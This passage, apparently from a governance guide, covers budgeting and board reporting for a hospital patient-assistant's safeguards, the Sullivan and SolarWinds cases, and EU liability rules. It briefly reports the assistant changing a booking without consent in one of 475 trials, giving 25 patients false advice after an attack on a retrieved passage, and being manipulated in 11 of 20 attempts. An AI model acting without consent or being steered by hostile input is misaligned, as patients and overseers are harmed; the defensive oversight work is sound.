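| Task | Staff hours | Cost | Whose budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the rules on unsafe replies and the longest safe waits | 120 | $18,000 | Chief medical officer |
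| Approve the documents that the assistant searches | 200 | $30,000 | Chief medical officer |
| Find every AI system and keep the list current | 600 | $60,000 | CIO |
| Redesign the assistant's permissions and build the halt switches | 1,500 | $150,000 | CIO |
| Record where training messages came from and recheck ratings | 400 | $40,000 | Head of data science |
| Four rounds of attack tests, with $100,000 for outside testers | 640 | $162,000 | CISO |
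| Monitoring, with $50,000 for software and storage | 900 | $140,000 | CISO |
| Rehearsals, and $60,000 to keep a response firm on call | 160 | $76,000 | CISO |
| Answer the messages that the assistant refers to nurses, and confirm some cancellations | 2,068 | $124,000 | Head of outpatient services |
| Keep one nurse on the phone line overnight on weekends | 1,248 | $75,000 | Head of outpatient services |
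| **All** | **7,836** | **$875,000** | |

The hours add up to a little more than four full-time jobs, and nurses do over 40 percent of the work. Only 43 percent of the $875,000 goes through the CISO's budget. That share would pay people to find dangerous replies but not to answer patients in place of the AI, so the officers should present one joint request. The total doesn't include AI tools for defense, which belong in a separate request.

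Outpatient services pays for the nurses because it benefits from the assistant. If the security department paid, the assistant would look cheaper than it is, and the CISO would have to weigh nurses' pay against firewalls every year. Suppose the assistant saves $700,000 a year in phone staff. With the cost of its protections included, it would lose money in the first year and roughly break even in the second, when the hospital no longer has to pay for the redesign or the new rules. The head of outpatient services would have to argue that shorter waits are worth the loss, or shut the assistant down.

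Suppose the finance chief offers $800,000. It would be better to drop the weekend night nurse and close the assistant when the phone line closes, at eight, than to cut every budget line by about 9 percent, which would leave the phone unanswered at hours nobody had chosen. Dropping the nurse and closing the assistant at eight saves the missing $75,000 and leaves the remaining protections intact, though some patients lose a service. A chief executive who wants the assistant open all night without the nurse should accept that risk in writing.

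The funding request should ask for authority as well as money. Paying for tests does little good if nobody has to act on a failure, so the request should also confirm who may halt the assistant and that the CISO can delay a release by two weeks. The chief executive is more likely to read these powers carefully in a funding request than in a separate policy.

### What to tell the board

The board needs facts that could change one of its decisions. In July, a month after the attack on the heartburn passage, the hospital's report might contain the following.

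| Item | Entry | Decision for the board |
|---|---|---|
| Systems by worst action | Two could kill someone: the patient assistant and the dose checker | Whether the benefits justify running them |
| Overdue tests | The red team was due to attack the dose checker by April 30 and hasn't | Pay for outside testers, or restrict the dose checker |
| Time to halt | 14 minutes from the first phone call to the last reply, in a surprise drill at 2 a.m. on a Sunday | Whether to pay for a simpler switch |
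| Accepted risks | The assistant changed one booking without consent in 475 trials; the head of outpatient services, by name, accepts this until September 30 | Whether the board agrees |
| Harm to patients | 25 patients received false advice; a nurse noticed after seven hours | Whether to pay for faster detection |

This is more useful to a board than "We blocked 41,000 hostile messages last quarter, up 30 percent." That number could have risen because attackers tried harder, the filter became more sensitive or more patients used the assistant. A director can't tell which, and wouldn't act differently in any of the three cases. The number of staff who have completed AI training has much the same defect. A useful check is to ask what the board would do if a number doubled, and to leave it out if the answer is nothing.

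About half of the organizations in KPMG's survey measured their security by the number of incidents (53 percent), how quickly they repaired vulnerabilities (52 percent) and the average time to detect an attack (51 percent). KPMG suggests that boards need a few other measures, including how long attackers stay inside the network and how often staff fall for fake emails. These measures are better for the company as a whole, but the hospital could do well on all of them while the assistant told patients that chest tightness was harmless.

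Directors may need help with the entries. In Splunk's survey, 85 percent of CISOs said other executives' weak grasp of cybersecurity was an obstacle to working together, and 73 percent said their leaders expected unrealistically fast repairs. The CISO should explain early that if the model has a flaw, the hospital can restrict the assistant within an hour but may never be able to remove the flaw.

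The CISO should present the report in person and spend a few minutes with the directors without the CIO or the chief executive in the room. Otherwise, an overdue test that embarrasses the CIO could disappear from the draft before the board sees it.

### What happened to Joe Sullivan

Two American cases come up whenever security officers discuss their own legal risk. In one of them, an officer became a convicted criminal.

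Joe Sullivan joined Uber as chief security officer in 2015, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating the company's 2014 data breach. In November 2016, he testified to the FTC under oath about Uber's security. Ten days later, he learned that hackers had again exploited the weakness behind the 2014 breach and taken records of about 57 million users and drivers, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*).

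Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty program, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. In return, they signed an agreement that described the break-in as research and falsely stated that they had taken no data. Sullivan told the chief executive about the agreement but did not tell the FTC or Uber's general counsel. He also approved new statements to the FTC that the company's stored data was encrypted, although some of the data the hackers took was not. Sullivan then gave a false account to the new chief executive, who arrived in 2017. When the truth came out, Uber fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach.

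In October 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, which means concealing someone else's felony. He received three years' probation, a $50,000 fine and, according to Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023), 200 hours of community service. An appeals court upheld both convictions in March 2025 and refused to rehear the case that November. The case ended on June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal, as its *Order List* (2026) shows.

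In *USA v. Sullivan*, Judge McKeown (2025) wrote for the appeals court that permission to enter a computer must exist at the time of entry, so an agreement signed afterward couldn't make the hackers' access legal. Sullivan argued that a security chief had no personal duty to inform the FTC. The court didn't need to decide that, because Uber clearly had such a duty and the jury must have found that Sullivan willfully caused the company to break it. The fact that he had told the chief executive was not a defense either.

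### What happened to Timothy Brown

The other case was about what a company tells investors. Hackers working for Russia had put malicious code into an update of SolarWinds' network software, and thousands of organizations installed the update. In October 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, claiming that they had misled investors about the company's security. In July 2024, the judge dismissed most of the claims but let the SEC pursue one about a security statement on the company's website.

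The two sides told the court in July 2025 that they had reached a settlement, according to the law firm Freshfields. In November, the SEC dropped the case, and SolarWinds and Brown agreed not to seek their legal fees. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) records that the dismissal is "with prejudice," so the agency can't bring the same charges again. The SEC also said that it acted at its own discretion and that the decision doesn't necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

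The American Banker headline *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* slightly overstates the outcome, because no court ruled on whether the website statement was fraudulent. A future SEC could sue another officer over a similar statement.

### What the two cases mean for AI

The two cases concern honesty after an attack and honesty in public statements, and AI makes both somewhat harder. Neither officer faced charges simply because hackers got in. Neither case involved AI, and the cases don't establish how well a company has to protect an AI system.

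An officer's statement can be true when made and become false when the system changes. Suppose the hospital told a regulator in January that a nurse confirms every cancellation the assistant makes, and engineers later limited those checks to three departments. If the regulator still relies on the old statement, the CISO has to make sure someone corrects it. A supplier's update to the model can also make a statement false, so the hospital should keep a list of what it has told outsiders about the assistant and check the list after each major change.

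Advertising poses a similar danger. If the hospital's website promised that nobody could manipulate the assistant while the CISO had a report that 11 of 20 attempts had succeeded, the hospital would be doing much what the SEC accused SolarWinds of doing.

If a stranger tricks the assistant into revealing a thousand records and asks for money to keep quiet, the Uber decision means the hospital can't turn the theft into a red team exercise by signing a contract afterward. Testers need written permission before they start. McKeown left open whether a bug bounty program can give that permission in advance, so a signed agreement with each tester is safer than an invitation on a website.

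### What European law asks of boards

Article 20 of NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, makes an organization's management body responsible for approving its security measures and overseeing how staff carry them out. The managers on that body must take training, and EU countries must make it possible to hold these managers liable if the organization breaks the rules on those measures. Each country applies the directive through its own law, and different liability rules may protect officials at public institutions.

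A hospital group with 6,000 staff in the EU would normally count as an "essential" entity, the directive's stricter category. Countries must set the maximum fine for essential entities at no less than €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher. If an organization ignores orders to fix a problem, the authorities can also seek to temporarily bar its chief executive from management.

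Article 5 of DORA, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, gives the management body final responsibility for risks from information technology. It must set the level of risk the firm will tolerate, approve the plans for keeping services running, and provide and regularly review the necessary budget. Its members must also keep their own knowledge up to date.

Both laws cover the networks and software an AI system runs on, though neither sets separate board duties for AI. A bank's directors couldn't defend themselves by saying that the CISO was looking after the chatbot. They would want minutes showing that they had read a report like the hospital's, asked about the overdue test and either paid for it or restricted the system. A CISO can point this out when the board is reluctant to discuss the budget.

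### Whether personal liability helps

In Splunk's survey, 78 percent of CISOs were concerned about their own liability for security incidents, up from 56 percent a year earlier. Axios reported that security professionals were divided over the Sullivan case.

The argument for personal liability is that the company pays the fines, and a large company can treat them as a cost of doing business. An executive who delays a repair may get a bonus for launching on time, while patients bear the danger. The prospect of a criminal record gives executives a personal reason not to take such risks, especially when someone suggests paying hackers to sign a false statement.

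However, American Banker reports that industry leaders feared the SEC's approach would discourage CISOs from recording weaknesses, because their honest internal assessments could be used against them. This would be especially harmful for AI, where much of the work consists of recording failures. Without a written record of the assistant's failed test, nobody would have paid for the repair.

Liability could also drive good people out of the job. Splunk concludes from its survey that CISOs are staying despite the pressure, but a survey of current CISOs can't include those who have left. The 78 percent figure measures worry and doesn't show that anyone has kept quiet or resigned. The Uber case doesn't show that other officers became more careful, either.

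Punishing officers for lies and concealment gives them a reason to document and report problems, since the record is their best defense. Punishing them because an attack succeeded would be unfair and probably counterproductive. Even an assistant that passes the hospital's tests could give a dangerous reply once in 200 hostile attempts, and no CISO could promise otherwise. When the underlying failure is a refusal to pay for a known repair, whoever refused should be liable, which is roughly the aim of NIS2 and DORA.

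This doesn't remove the fear entirely, because the other side can still use a candid internal report as evidence in a case about public statements. The best precaution is to record what happened next as well. "The assistant fails this test" looks much better in court when it is followed by a record of who received the warning, what they decided and when.

### Protecting the officers

Written risk acceptance is the cheapest protection for a CISO. If the head of outpatient services accepted in writing the risk shown by the one changed booking in 475 trials, the signed record shows that the CISO disclosed it. The acceptance protects the CISO only if it described the risk accurately, and the CISO must still report any new danger that appears before it expires. The CISO should be able to retrieve the record after leaving the job, through a lawyer if necessary, because investigations can start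 years later.

Directors' and officers' insurance can pay for lawyers and some settlements, but a CISO may not count as an "officer" under the policy, despite the title. It is worth asking the insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covers the CISO, that it covers the cost of responding to an investigation before anyone files charges, and that it has no exclusion for AI. These policies usually exclude deliberate crimes after a final court decision, and the law may forbid insuring some fines. The hospital's cyber insurance is a separate policy that mainly covers the hospital's own losses.

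With an indemnity, the company itself promises to pay the officer's legal costs. It should cover costs as they arise, since few people can pay lawyers for several years while they wait to be reimbursed, and it should continue after the officer leaves. An indemnity protects the officer only as far as the company can afford to pay, and a company generally can't legally indemnify someone who acted in bad faith.

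Officers also need to know that the hospital's lawyers represent the hospital, whose interests may differ from the CISO's after an attack. The CISO's contract can provide for an independent lawyer in that case.

None of these would have saved Sullivan from a conviction for concealment, but a direct line to the board might have, if he had been willing to use it. Directors who learned of the breach in 2016 could have insisted on telling the FTC. The hospital's CISO should have the right to call the chair of the board's audit committee without asking the chief executive, and should sometimes use it for routine matters so that a call doesn't seem disloyal. New York's rule for financial firms already requires a written report to the board every year, but bad news should reach the board sooner than that.

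Chief information officers and chief security officers should ask for insurance, an indemnity and access to the board before accepting the job, because after a breach the company's lawyers may advise it to promise nothing.
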